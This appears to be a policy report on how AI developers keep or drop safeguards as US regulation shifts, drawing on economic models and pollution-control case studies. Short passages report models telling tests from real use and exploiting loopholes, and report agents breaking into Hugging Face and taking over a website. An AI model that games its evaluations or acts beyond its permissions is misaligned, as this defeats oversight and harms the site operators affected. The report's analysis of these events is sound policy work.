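# How AI developers adjust safety practices when regulation might be relaxed

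## What AI developers have promised and how US policy has shifted

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, use safeguards, which are measures to prevent or reduce serious harm from those models. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, train them to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the models answer, and watch for misuse after release. Congress has passed no law requiring these safeguards across the industry. A company deciding whether to keep a safeguard therefore has to guess what the law will require in a year or two, and US policy has shifted enough to change the reasonable guess more than once since 2023.

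The guess matters because safeguards cost money, and some reduce sales. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review with advisers from 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out that limiting what a model can do may conflict with commercial aims. They give the example of coding, a skill that honest customers will pay well for but that is also useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

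### What a safety framework contains

A commitment is a company's published statement that it will keep or adopt a safeguard, which may or may not match what the company does. Developers put their most important commitments in a safety framework, a public policy on how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with such a framework, more than double the number a year earlier. In the next edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted that most such risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of these practices into law.

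A framework's central element is a conditional promise. For example, if tests cannot rule out that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will add stronger protections before releasing it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI did something close to this in 2025. They tested new models, could not rule out the danger, and reported adding tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. The rule is cautious because it does not require a company to show that a model is dangerous before adding protections. But it leaves a lot to judgment, since the company typically designs the tests, interprets the results and chooses the protections.

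Judging whether a model has dangerous abilities has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so the tests can miss a dangerous ability. A company's safety framework can therefore become less effective even if no one there decides to weaken it.

A company's promise, its practice and its legal duty can each change without the others. A company might delete the biological-weapons promise from its framework but keep running the same filter because its customers or staff want it. It might also keep the promise but cut the number of people who review what the filter catches. A legislature might turn the promise into a legal duty, or later repeal that duty, without engineers changing what they do. Outsiders can easily compare two versions of a published framework but rarely learn how many reviewers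 are working, so evidence about what AI companies promise is much better than evidence about what they do.

### Why a rule can lose its grip before it changes

A rollback is the repeal, blocking, delay or non-enforcement of a rule. In an enacted rollback, a government has changed the rule, for instance by repealing it. In a rollback by non-enforcement, the rule remains in place, but officials stop pursuing companies that break it. In an expected rollback, the rule still binds companies, but they think it soon won't.

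A company can change its safety practices because of a forecast alone. Suppose a misuse filter costs $10 million a year to run, and the penalty for operating without one will be $40 million if a planned rule takes effect next year. If the company puts the chance of the rule at 50%, it faces an expected penalty of $20 million, so the filter is worth its cost. If an election then leads the company to lower its estimate to 10%, the expected penalty falls to $4 million, which is $6 million less than the filter costs, even though no legislator has voted on anything. Early withdrawal means dropping or weakening a safeguard because a rollback is expected, before the rule has changed.

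The numbers are invented and leave out every reason for keeping a filter other than the fine, but the reasoning they illustrate applies in both directions. A company that expects a new or stricter rule, or stricter enforcement of an old one, has a reason to build the safeguard before it has to. Hiring and training a testing team takes time, and a company that waits for the final vote may not be ready when the rule takes effect.

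### From the 2023 pledges to the turn toward competitiveness

Federal policy on advanced AI started with voluntary pledges that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made at the White House in July 2023, under President Joe Biden. The companies agreed, among other things, to test models for serious risks before release, with outside experts taking part, and to share information about those risks with governments and one another. They intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

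In 2023, AI regulation looked likely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI was openly arguing for licenses for powerful models, while the European Union was reworking its AI Act to deal with generative AI and world governments were gathering for an AI Safety Summit. In October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, among other provisions, directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and the results of their safety tests.

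An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it. President Donald Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This enacted rollback removed the basis for the reporting duty. The companies' pledges of July 2023 were never part of the order, so they remained in place, but a federal rule to back them had become less likely.

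The new administration said it aimed to win the AI race, and published an AI Action Plan in July 2025. In December, Trump signed an order on state AI laws. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the order's goal of American AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework." Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge more burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some federal grants. In March 2026, the White House released a legislative framework that urged Congress to override such laws.

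Much of this remained a threat. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that by mid-June the White House had given no sign that it had sued any state over an AI law or withheld any money, and that state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before. Half a year after the order, developers subject to a state law still had to comply, even though a rollback was expected. Even in this period, CSIS saw an emerging consensus on a modest kind of regulation that would require developers to write and publish safety frameworks.

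### Concern rises in 2026

The Trump administration spent months dismissing national security worries about AI, and engaged with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates the administration's change in tone to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. In June, Trump set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, the most advanced at any given time.

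Within days, members of the House released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks, according to a Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Bullock thought it was the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so much state law.

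According to Rep. Whitesides's office, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development.

In September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) listed what had come out within a few weeks. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May and used it as a message board, and company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI had also just released a model that was harder to monitor than its predecessors. Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that legislation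 was needed to require independent monitors inside all AI companies. By the end of the month, several leading developers had signed a voluntary accord at a White House meeting. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting as aimed at Americans' fears about the technology.

This evidence about the public mood is second-hand, since it comes from reporters' and politicians' impressions. It is consistent with a later poll, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown in AI. The public mood did not quickly produce law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

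In October the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The White House later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Democrats won the November elections and were due to take control of Congress in January 2027.

### Three proposals, none of them law

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which the three journalists call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable."

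The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with two more members from each party. It targeted catastrophic risk, which the bill text from Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident of certain kinds, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the same office, lists penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for breaching the bill's emergency provisions. The July version also barred states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in this area. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place and is the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding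 federal safety standards. Obernolte has not signed on to the revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing scheme in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. As under FRONTIER, independent organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say the act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing, which suggests that White House policy had shifted considerably since January 2025.

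The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three proposals. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November and had a discussion draft ready by early December. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes a law under which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise." Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The regulator could also require developers to limit how fast their models gain capabilities.

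The SAFE AI Act's weak point is its timetable. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed the bill and Trump signed it in January 2027, those provisions would take effect in July 2028, four months before a presidential election. A developer planning for 2027 would have to consider that the bill might never pass, might pass in weaker form, or might take effect only months before a new administration could reconsider it.

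A rollback also remained possible. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft bill that would have both imposed a federal duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported in October that Democrats feared Republicans would push through their preferred bill between the election and the start of the new Congress. That period was still under way in early December.

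At the end of 2026, AI developers thus faced both a possible rollback and a possible tightening of regulation, which makes it hard to infer their motives from their behavior. A company that weakened a safeguard that autumn may have done so because it expected a rollback, but three strict bills had also been proposed, so it may have had another reason. A company that kept its safeguards may have believed in them, or may have been preparing for the SAFE AI Act. Industries where rules have been coming and going for longer offer a better chance of telling such motives apart. They may help show when companies drop safeguards ahead of an expected rollback, when they keep them anyway, and what makes a commitment last after the politics behind it has changed. The same questions then apply to AI developers.

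## Three views of why a company keeps a safeguard

People who explain why companies restrain themselves usually stress either the law a company expects, the trouble it would have with courts, customers, staff and neighbors even without a law, or what its rivals are doing. Few think only one of these matters. But the three views lead to different forecasts about a rollback, so this report considers the strongest version of each before combining them in a single calculation.

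### The law a company expects

On the expected-law view, a company keeps a safeguard either to avoid a penalty or to persuade voters and legislators that a stricter rule is unnecessary. Both motives depend on a threat, so the company has less reason to pay for the safeguard as the threat weakens. The earlier example of the misuse filter shows the penalty motive. The persuasion motive can apply even before any rule exists.

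Businesses have been fairly open about regulating themselves to avoid government regulation. A technical director at the trade association for American appliance makers once argued that an industry could avoid regulation only if it was willing to "move faster than the government." In 1995, six of Wall Street's biggest securities firms agreed to tighten their controls on selling derivatives, hoping to head off legal restrictions. Both examples come from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), which presents a formal model of this motive.

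Maxwell and colleagues' 1998 draft describes the model in three stages. First, companies in a polluting industry choose how much to cut their pollution voluntarily, if at all. Consumers then see what the companies have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they campaign, they pay to inform themselves and organize, and then both sides spend money on lobbying, which determines how much more the government makes the companies cut. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods.

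What gives the companies their opening is the cost of politics. Suppose consumers could win pollution cuts worth $100 million to them, but only through a campaign that costs $30 million. A voluntary cut worth a little over $70 million then leaves them with nothing to gain from campaigning. The companies do less than the law would have required and save their own lobbying money as well. If campaigning becomes cheaper, say $10 million, they have to offer cuts worth $90 million. If it would cost more than $100 million, no one will campaign and the companies can safely do nothing. (The figures are invented, and they ignore a complication in the model, which is that voluntary cuts also change what a campaign would win.)

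Voluntary restraint therefore grows with the threat of regulation, but sometimes only up to a point. Maxwell and colleagues show that when campaigning is very cheap, companies may give up on voluntary cuts because satisfying consumers would cost more than fighting them. A company that considers a law inevitable gains nothing by trying to forestall it. It may still prepare to comply, but only with what it expects the law to require, and by the law's deadlines.

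To test the idea, the three economists looked at 17 toxic chemicals whose release US law did not restrict at the time. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Congress had passed a law in 1986 requiring manufacturers to report their releases, and the public saw the first figures in 1989. In 1991, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of the 17 chemicals to half the 1988 level by 1995. It offered favorable publicity and a little technical help but threatened no penalties. Releases of the 17 fell by 42% from 1991 to 1994, while releases of the other chemicals on the reporting list fell by 22%.

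A national decline can have many causes, so Maxwell and colleagues also compared states. They measured the threat of regulation by membership per head in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, reasoning that a state with many members already has people organized to demand a law. Because pollution might itself affect who joins or where members live, they used membership predicted from state traits such as education and voting instead of the actual count. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped. Release rates also converged across the country, except in Montana, where they did not fall. The economists cautiously suggest that campaigning in Montana was still too costly for companies to worry about regulation.

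This is decent evidence that companies respond to organized opponents, but weaker evidence that they respond to the prospect of a law. Sierra Club members can lobby a legislature, but they can also organize a boycott or find plaintiffs for a lawsuit, and a plant that cut its releases for fear of either would produce the same pattern in the data. Innes and Sam (2008), in a later study of the EPA program, list several such motives, including avoiding future liability and drawing fewer inspections. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, raises another possibility, that pollution is a symptom of wasteful production and companies reduce the two together.

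The reporting law and the EPA program probably increased the threat of regulation, so the data provide little evidence of what companies do when that threat fades. Maxwell and colleagues also assume that companies cannot undo their voluntary cuts, for instance because they have built them into the production line or tied their brand to them. If they are right, a fading threat does not change existing safeguards and affects only companies that have not acted yet. Someone who holds the expected-law view must therefore also assume that withdrawing safeguards is possible and saves money in order to predict that companies will do it.

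The voluntary pledges that AI companies made in 2023 fit this view fairly well. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023), the companies present their promises as a way to advance a legal regime for generative AI, which looked likely at the time. Some critics interpreted the events of September 2026 similarly. After the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, these critics suspected them of courting investors before their companies' share listings and positioning themselves for the midterm elections, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, doubted that companies would do enough without a legal threat. He said the voluntary accord that the companies had signed at the White House that month was "no substitute for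 hard law," at a time when new generations of models were arriving weeks apart.

### Pressure without a rule

The other-pressures view holds that a rule is only one of the things that can make a safeguard worth its cost, and often not the main one. The best-known evidence comes from *Social License and Environment Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002), a study of 14 pulp mills in Washington State, Georgia, British Columbia, Australia and New Zealand, with about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, activists and others. The researchers saw the industry as a demanding test because pulp mills compete fiercely, make money only intermittently and have found it hard to win customers with a greener product. A manager who wants money for something the law does not require has to argue hard for it.

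Many mills spent the money anyway. Managers said they needed a "social license," meaning acceptance from the mill's neighbors and the wider public. One mill paid $13 million for an odor control system that no law required, and complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50. Managers at another mill, which thousands of motorists passed every day, were willing to pay for condensers to remove a steam plume that was almost entirely water.

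At a third company, Greenpeace activists climbed the head office and hung a banner across the front. Executives later said this was when senior management began to take the environment seriously. Over the next several years, the company's mill cut its discharge of oxygen-depleting waste from about 15,000 pounds a day to about 5,000. Gunningham and colleagues credit bad publicity for the early part of the drop. They think the later part was partly due to a stricter permit that the company expected.

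A companion study, *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003), found that nine mills in the United States and Canada discharged, on average, 38% of the oxygen-depleting waste that their permits allowed. It found no consistent difference between jurisdictions, although American regulators had a reputation for punishing violations more readily than those in the other countries. If fear of penalties had been the main influence, mills under harsher regulators should have been cleaner.

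Two mills in the same US state offer a more telling comparison, since the same agencies enforced the same laws at both. One had an exemplary record. It stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of downtown offices, and several environmental groups monitored the water around it. The other was the main employer in a small town miles from any large city, and its record was poor, even though its parent company was more profitable than most in the study.

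Both studies still give law an important role. Kagan and colleagues attribute most of the industry's improvement to decades of tightening rules and political pressure, and conclude that regulation "still matters greatly." Some of the local pressure also depended on law. Mills in New Zealand became more attentive to their neighbors after a statute let residents challenge permits and so delay new projects. In British Columbia, managers feared a government scorecard that named the worst polluters. Repealing laws like these would weaken the neighbors as well as the regulator. Gunningham and colleagues also observe that, after two decades of tightening, many businesspeople assumed that any harm they caused would sooner or later bring public censure, government action or a lawsuit. When managers talked about their social license, they were therefore partly anticipating long-term legal consequences.

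This pressure had limits. People notice the smell of a pulp mill on their own, but for dioxin someone has to measure it, explain why it is dangerous and organize people around it. One Canadian mill ignored complaints about unsightly waste drying on a riverbank because it was confident that the group complaining lacked the political leverage and scientific evidence to do it much harm. Cost was another limit. The paper company Champion spent $330 million on its mill in Canton, North Carolina, and brought one kind of pollution far below what the EPA eventually required. When pulp prices then fell, the mill had much higher capital costs than its competitors, and Champion sold it in 1999.

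People who agree on little else support the other-pressures view for AI. In September 2026 President Trump said that AI companies understood they had to "self-police" and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. Kinnard (2026) reports in *'We can't stifle it'* that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for the safety of its own products. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the White House accord "in many ways a positive step," though one that left questions open. In the commercial version of the argument, businesses prefer to buy from a developer they trust. Fortune used "Safety leads to sales" as a section heading in a profile of Anthropic.

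Supporters often mention courts as the other source of pressure. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that voluntary commitments can become industry best practice, which can then become the basis of negligence lawsuits, even if no legislature acts. If a developer drops a safeguard its competitors still use, an injured person's lawyer could use that comparison against it.

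Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, explains why the threat of a lawsuit may not be enough to make a company guard against the worst harms. A company cannot lose more than it has, so the threat stops growing once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. Friedman doubts that any AI company could pay for a catastrophe on that scale. He proposes making the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot, which would also give them a reason to watch one another.

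The comparison with pulp mills is weakest for neighbors. People living near a mill notice when its odor control fails, but outsiders rarely see cuts to safeguards inside an AI company. Its employees do see them, so they may have to fill the role that neighbors filled for the mills. Employees have some power to do this. The executives' calls for a slowdown in September 2026 came after a little-known Anthropic engineer had resigned and asked for a pause. But employees can also be vulnerable. ABC News reports that in October three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules" were stifling safety work.

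### What rivals do

On the rivals view, competition matters more than law or public pressure. If other companies drop a costly safeguard, a company that keeps it loses customers and investors, and perhaps its place among the leading developers. Its managers may want to keep the safeguard but conclude that they can't if their rivals don't.

Friedman thinks this is happening in AI, where the first company to sell a much more capable model may gain market share and easier access to capital. He quotes Elon Musk, who said that fear of a *Terminator* future had slowed his work on AI and humanoid robots until he realized that others would build them anyway. "I'd rather be a participant," Musk said. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also spoken of the tension between safety and commercial pressure.

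*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

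A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, as long as the AI is safe, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all n teams have chosen the same safety level. One of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI has become more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost. That happens at

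s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, enmity e = 1 and μ = 1, the safety level is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. Halving enmity lowers it to 60% for five teams and to zero for two. A larger μ also lowers the chance of disaster, because differences in capability then mostly decide who wins, and a team gains little by reducing safety.

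Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability or if both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, the leading team can take precautions if it is far ahead, but it has to cut them to stay in front if the second team is close behind. AI developers publish test scores for most new models, so they usually have a good idea of how close their competitors are.

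The model helps show which conditions make a race worse, but it can't show that competition matters more than law, because it contains no law. It also leaves out customers and courts, so a team is restrained only by its own dislike of a disaster. A rule requiring every team to keep s above some minimum would stop teams from cutting further, so someone who believes in the model might strongly favor regulation. The race also has a single winner, whereas Fortune describes an AI industry in which the performance rankings can change overnight.

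Maxwell and colleagues reach the related conclusion that companies can restrain one another voluntarily if the threat of a law is credible. When companies can't coordinate, each would like the others to pay for the cuts that keep the law away. Some restraint still survives, because a company will do its share if its refusal would be enough to bring on the law.

Events in September 2026 give the rivals view some support. Amodei asked the leading companies to slow down together, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also called for letting safety measures catch up, as one would expect from people who think slowing down alone is futile. Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). But competition evidently doesn't settle every decision. Kinnard notes that later the same month OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over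 safety concerns, with no agreement that its rivals would wait.

### The three views in one inequality

All three views concern the same decision, and a short inequality can hold them together. A company that already has a safeguard drops it when

S + M > ρK + V.

The left side is what the company gains by dropping the safeguard, where S is the running cost it saves and M is the sales it would otherwise lose to laxer rivals. On the right, ρ is the company's estimate of the chance that a rule will bind it during its planning period. K is the cost of then rebuilding the safeguard, plus any penalties. V is what the company loses from customers, courts and staff whether or not the rule returns. The expected-law view is mainly about ρK, the other-pressures view about V and the rivals view about M.

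Solving for ρ shows that the company drops the safeguard when ρ is below (S + M − V) / K. The table calculates this threshold for some invented figures, in millions of dollars.

| Situation | S | M | K | V | The company drops the safeguard if ρ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 0 | 60 | 15 | below 42% |
| Laxer rivals | 40 | 20 | 60 | 15 | below 75% |
| Strong outside pressure | 40 | 0 | 60 | 45 | (never drops it) |
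| Cheap to run | 4 | 0 | 60 | 15 | (never drops it) |
| Cheap to run, laxer rivals | 4 | 20 | 60 | 15 | below 15% |

In the starting case, the company saves $40 million by dropping the safeguard and loses $15 million from customers, courts and staff, for a net gain of $25 million. It would have to pay $60 million if the rule returned, so dropping the safeguard is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below about 42% (25/60). A company that puts the chance at 50% keeps the safeguard. If an election lowers its estimate to 30%, it drops the safeguard, which is the early withdrawal described in the expected-law view.

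If laxer rivals would take at least $20 million of its sales, the company drops the safeguard even if it thinks the rule is more likely than not to take effect. At $35 million, it would drop the safeguard for now even if it were certain it would have to rebuild it.

When outside pressure rises to $45 million, the company loses more by dropping the safeguard than it saves, even with no chance of a rule. It also keeps a safeguard that is already built and costs only $4 million a year to run, because dropping it would save little. An observer who saw only that the safeguards survived a rollback might credit the company with principles in both cases. The last row shows that the $4 million safeguard becomes vulnerable if keeping it reduces sales, as a filter might if it also blocked requests from honest customers.

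The inequality helps keep track of the arguments but is not a theory of how companies behave, and its terms affect one another. For example, dropping a safeguard can change ρ. Suppose the company in the starting case puts the chance of a rule at 30%, but expects that dropping the safeguard would cause an outcry and raise the chance to 50%. It would then expect to lose 0.5 × 60 + 15 = $45 million to save $40 million, so it keeps the safeguard. Keeping a safeguard to avoid making a rule more likely is the motive in Maxwell and colleagues' model, and it should be strongest for a company prominent enough for its own conduct to influence a legislature.

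M depends on what other companies do. If every company in an industry has the figures of the starting case and puts ρ at 60%, none wants to drop the safeguard while the others keep it, because M is zero and the threshold is 42%. But if enough of them drop it anyway to raise M to 20 for the rest, the threshold rises to 75% and the rest drop it too. The same forecast about the law can therefore lead an industry to keep the safeguard or abandon it, depending on whether enough companies drop it first. If the first company to drop it also wins customers from the others, it is harder for the industry to keep the safeguard.

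Managers' convictions are also missing, unless V includes what they would pay to avoid doing something they think is wrong, as it probably should. Kagan and colleagues rated the mills' managers on their commitment to environmental goals before analyzing the pollution data, and found that management style appeared to have an independent effect on pollution.

### Where the views part

Because each view can explain a good deal, the most useful evidence comes from situations in which they predict different things.

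A company cannot recover the one-off cost of building a safeguard by dropping it, so the expected-law view gives little reason to think a company will remove a safeguard with mostly one-off costs when a rule weakens. A company that has not built the safeguard yet may still decide to wait. The view gives more reason to expect the removal of safeguards with high running costs, because removing them saves money. AI safeguards are hard to sort into these two types. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests looks like a one-off cost, but the company has to do it again for the next model, which by Robinson's account is only weeks away. Developers therefore get frequent chances to drop a safeguard by leaving it out of a new model.

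People may also come to rely on a safeguard. Residents who have had ten years of clean air will probably object more if a smell returns than they would have if it had never gone away. If so, V grows with time, and a company should be more likely to keep an old safeguard after a rollback than a new one with the same costs. The expected-law view does not predict this. In AI, a hospital that has built its records system around a developer's privacy protections would protest if they disappeared. A filter that stops other people from making biological weapons seems less likely to have such defenders, because the people it protects have never noticed it.

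The other-pressures view also depends on someone noticing when a company drops a safeguard. If the view is right, we would expect companies to keep the safeguards that outsiders can see and cut back on the rest. If inspectors could see inside the company, one worried mainly about a regulator would instead keep whatever safeguards they check, even those the public never hears about.

Finally, the views differ on backstops, which are sources of pressure that remain when one rule is withdrawn, such as a second government, a court or a customer. For someone who stresses expected law, a state law that survives a federal rollback may be enough, since the company still faces a rule. Someone who stresses other pressures would also count courts and large customers. On the rivals view, a backstop's importance depends mainly on which companies it covers. A law that applies to every developer selling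 in California limits what a company can lose to laxer competitors there. A cautious customer who insists on safeguards from its own supplier raises V for that supplier, but doesn't stop rivals from winning other customers.

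## Pollution controls under rules that might be withdrawn

Coal-fired power plants offer a good test of whether a company's handling of a safeguard depends on whether the cost is upfront or ongoing. A plant can reduce its emissions of sulfur dioxide, a gas that damages lungs and causes acid rain, by installing a scrubber, which removes the gas from the exhaust. A scrubber costs a lot to build but little to run. The plant can instead switch to low-sulfur coal, which requires little new equipment but costs more for as long as the plant burns it. The EPA has issued several rules for these plants that courts or later presidents threatened to undo. Because plants report their emissions to the EPA, economists can study what owners did.

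### A rule that three states might escape

In May 2005, the EPA issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule for power plants in 28 eastern states. Coal plants across the country already had to hold a permit for each ton of sulfur dioxide they emitted, and could trade these permits. From January 2010, plants in the 28 states would have to give up two permits per ton instead of one. Permits issued before 2010 would still cover a full ton, so a plant that cut its emissions early could save its spare permits to use or sell later. Permit prices rose as soon as the EPA announced the rule.

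Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the region, argued in court that they should not be in it because their pollution had little effect on other states' air. Until the court ruled in December 2008, plant owners in those three states had much more reason than owners elsewhere in the region to think that the rule might never apply to them. Other lawsuits challenged the whole rule, and for a few months in 2008 it looked as if the court had ended it, but that uncertainty affected every plant in the region.

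Dorsey (2017) used this difference in *Waiting on the Courts* to measure how doubt about a rule affects emissions. The study compared 81 coal-burning units in the three states that brought challenges with 880 units in the other states under the rule and 200 in states the rule did not cover. Between 2004 and 2009, the average unit cut its sulfur dioxide emissions by 0.08 pounds per million British thermal units of fuel in the three states that brought challenges, 0.33 pounds in the other covered states, and 0.04 pounds in the states not covered.

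Those averages exaggerate the effect of doubt, because units in the three states were newer and cleaner to begin with. About 40% of them already had a scrubber in 2004, against 15% in the undisputed states. Dorsey therefore looked at how each unit's emissions changed over time, and found that units in the three states still cut emissions by about 0.13 pounds less than the others under the rule. Their cuts were statistically indistinguishable from those of units the rule had never covered, so the rule seems to have had little effect where it might not apply. In the published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), plants that were less likely to be regulated reduced pollution by 13% less on average.

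### Why waiting can pay

Dorsey's model of the decision has two periods, one before the ruling and one after. In the first period, a plant pays a known price for each ton it emits. In the second, it pays a high price if the court upholds the rule, which happens with probability ρ, and a low price otherwise. The plant can buy a scrubber in either period for a cost K, which it can't get back. A scrubber makes it cheaper to remove each ton, but a plant without one can still reduce its emissions by burning low-sulfur coal.

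Consider a plant that would want a scrubber if the court upheld the rule but not if the court struck it down. Let B₁ be the amount that a scrubber would save it in the first period, and B₀ the amount it would save in the second if the price turned out low. By waiting, the plant gives up B₁ for certain. In return, it avoids a purchase it would regret, which is worth K − B₀, if the court strikes the rule down. Ignoring interest, the plant should buy immediately only if

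B₁ ≥ (1 − ρ) × (K − B₀).

Suppose the scrubber costs $90 million and would save $30 million before the ruling, plus another $30 million afterwards if the rule fell. Waiting loses the first $30 million in savings. If the rule falls, waiting also saves $60 million, which is the purchase price minus the later savings. An owner who thinks the rule has an 80% chance of surviving expects that benefit to be worth $12 million (0.2 × 60), less than the $30 million lost by waiting, and buys now. An owner who puts the chance at 30% expects it to be worth $42 million, and waits. The two options are equal when the chance is 50%.

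The condition does not include the high price, because this plant would have a scrubber in the second period anyway if the court upheld the rule. The owner would therefore act sooner if the rule were more certain, but not if it were stricter.

The model covers the decision to build a safeguard, unlike the inequality in the previous section, which covers the decision to drop one. Dorsey assumes that a scrubber stays in place once the plant has bought it, so the model doesn't address what happens if a rule is struck down after plants have complied. The model predicts that doubt about the rule will lead plants to install fewer scrubbers and use more low-sulfur coal before the ruling, then rush to install scrubbers if the rule survives.

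### What the plants did

The predictions about scrubbers were largely accurate. Among units that had no scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely than others under the rule to have installed one by 2009. The court then excused Minnesota but told Florida and Texas to comply. In 2010, units in Florida and Texas became more likely than the others to install a scrubber, which fits the one to two years that construction usually takes. None of Minnesota's nine remaining units installed one, although nine is too few to prove much.

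The evidence on coal is weaker. Plants in the three states bought lower-sulfur coal while they waited and returned to higher-sulfur coal after the ruling. But the difference from other plants was only marginally significant, and it was no longer significant when Dorsey controlled for fixed differences between plants. The study shows fairly clearly that owners postponed a large one-off cost, but only suggests that they took on a running cost in the meantime.

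Dorsey checked whether Florida, Minnesota and Texas might have sued because their power companies were unusually hostile to pollution controls, and found no sign of this in how their plants had responded to an earlier sulfur dioxide program around 2000. Companies that owned plants both in the three states and elsewhere under the rule also made smaller cuts in the three states, which is hard to explain by their managers' attitudes. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. When the comparison was limited to plants near the three states, the estimated effect fell by roughly half, and it was no longer statistically significant in the version that allowed for fixed differences between units.

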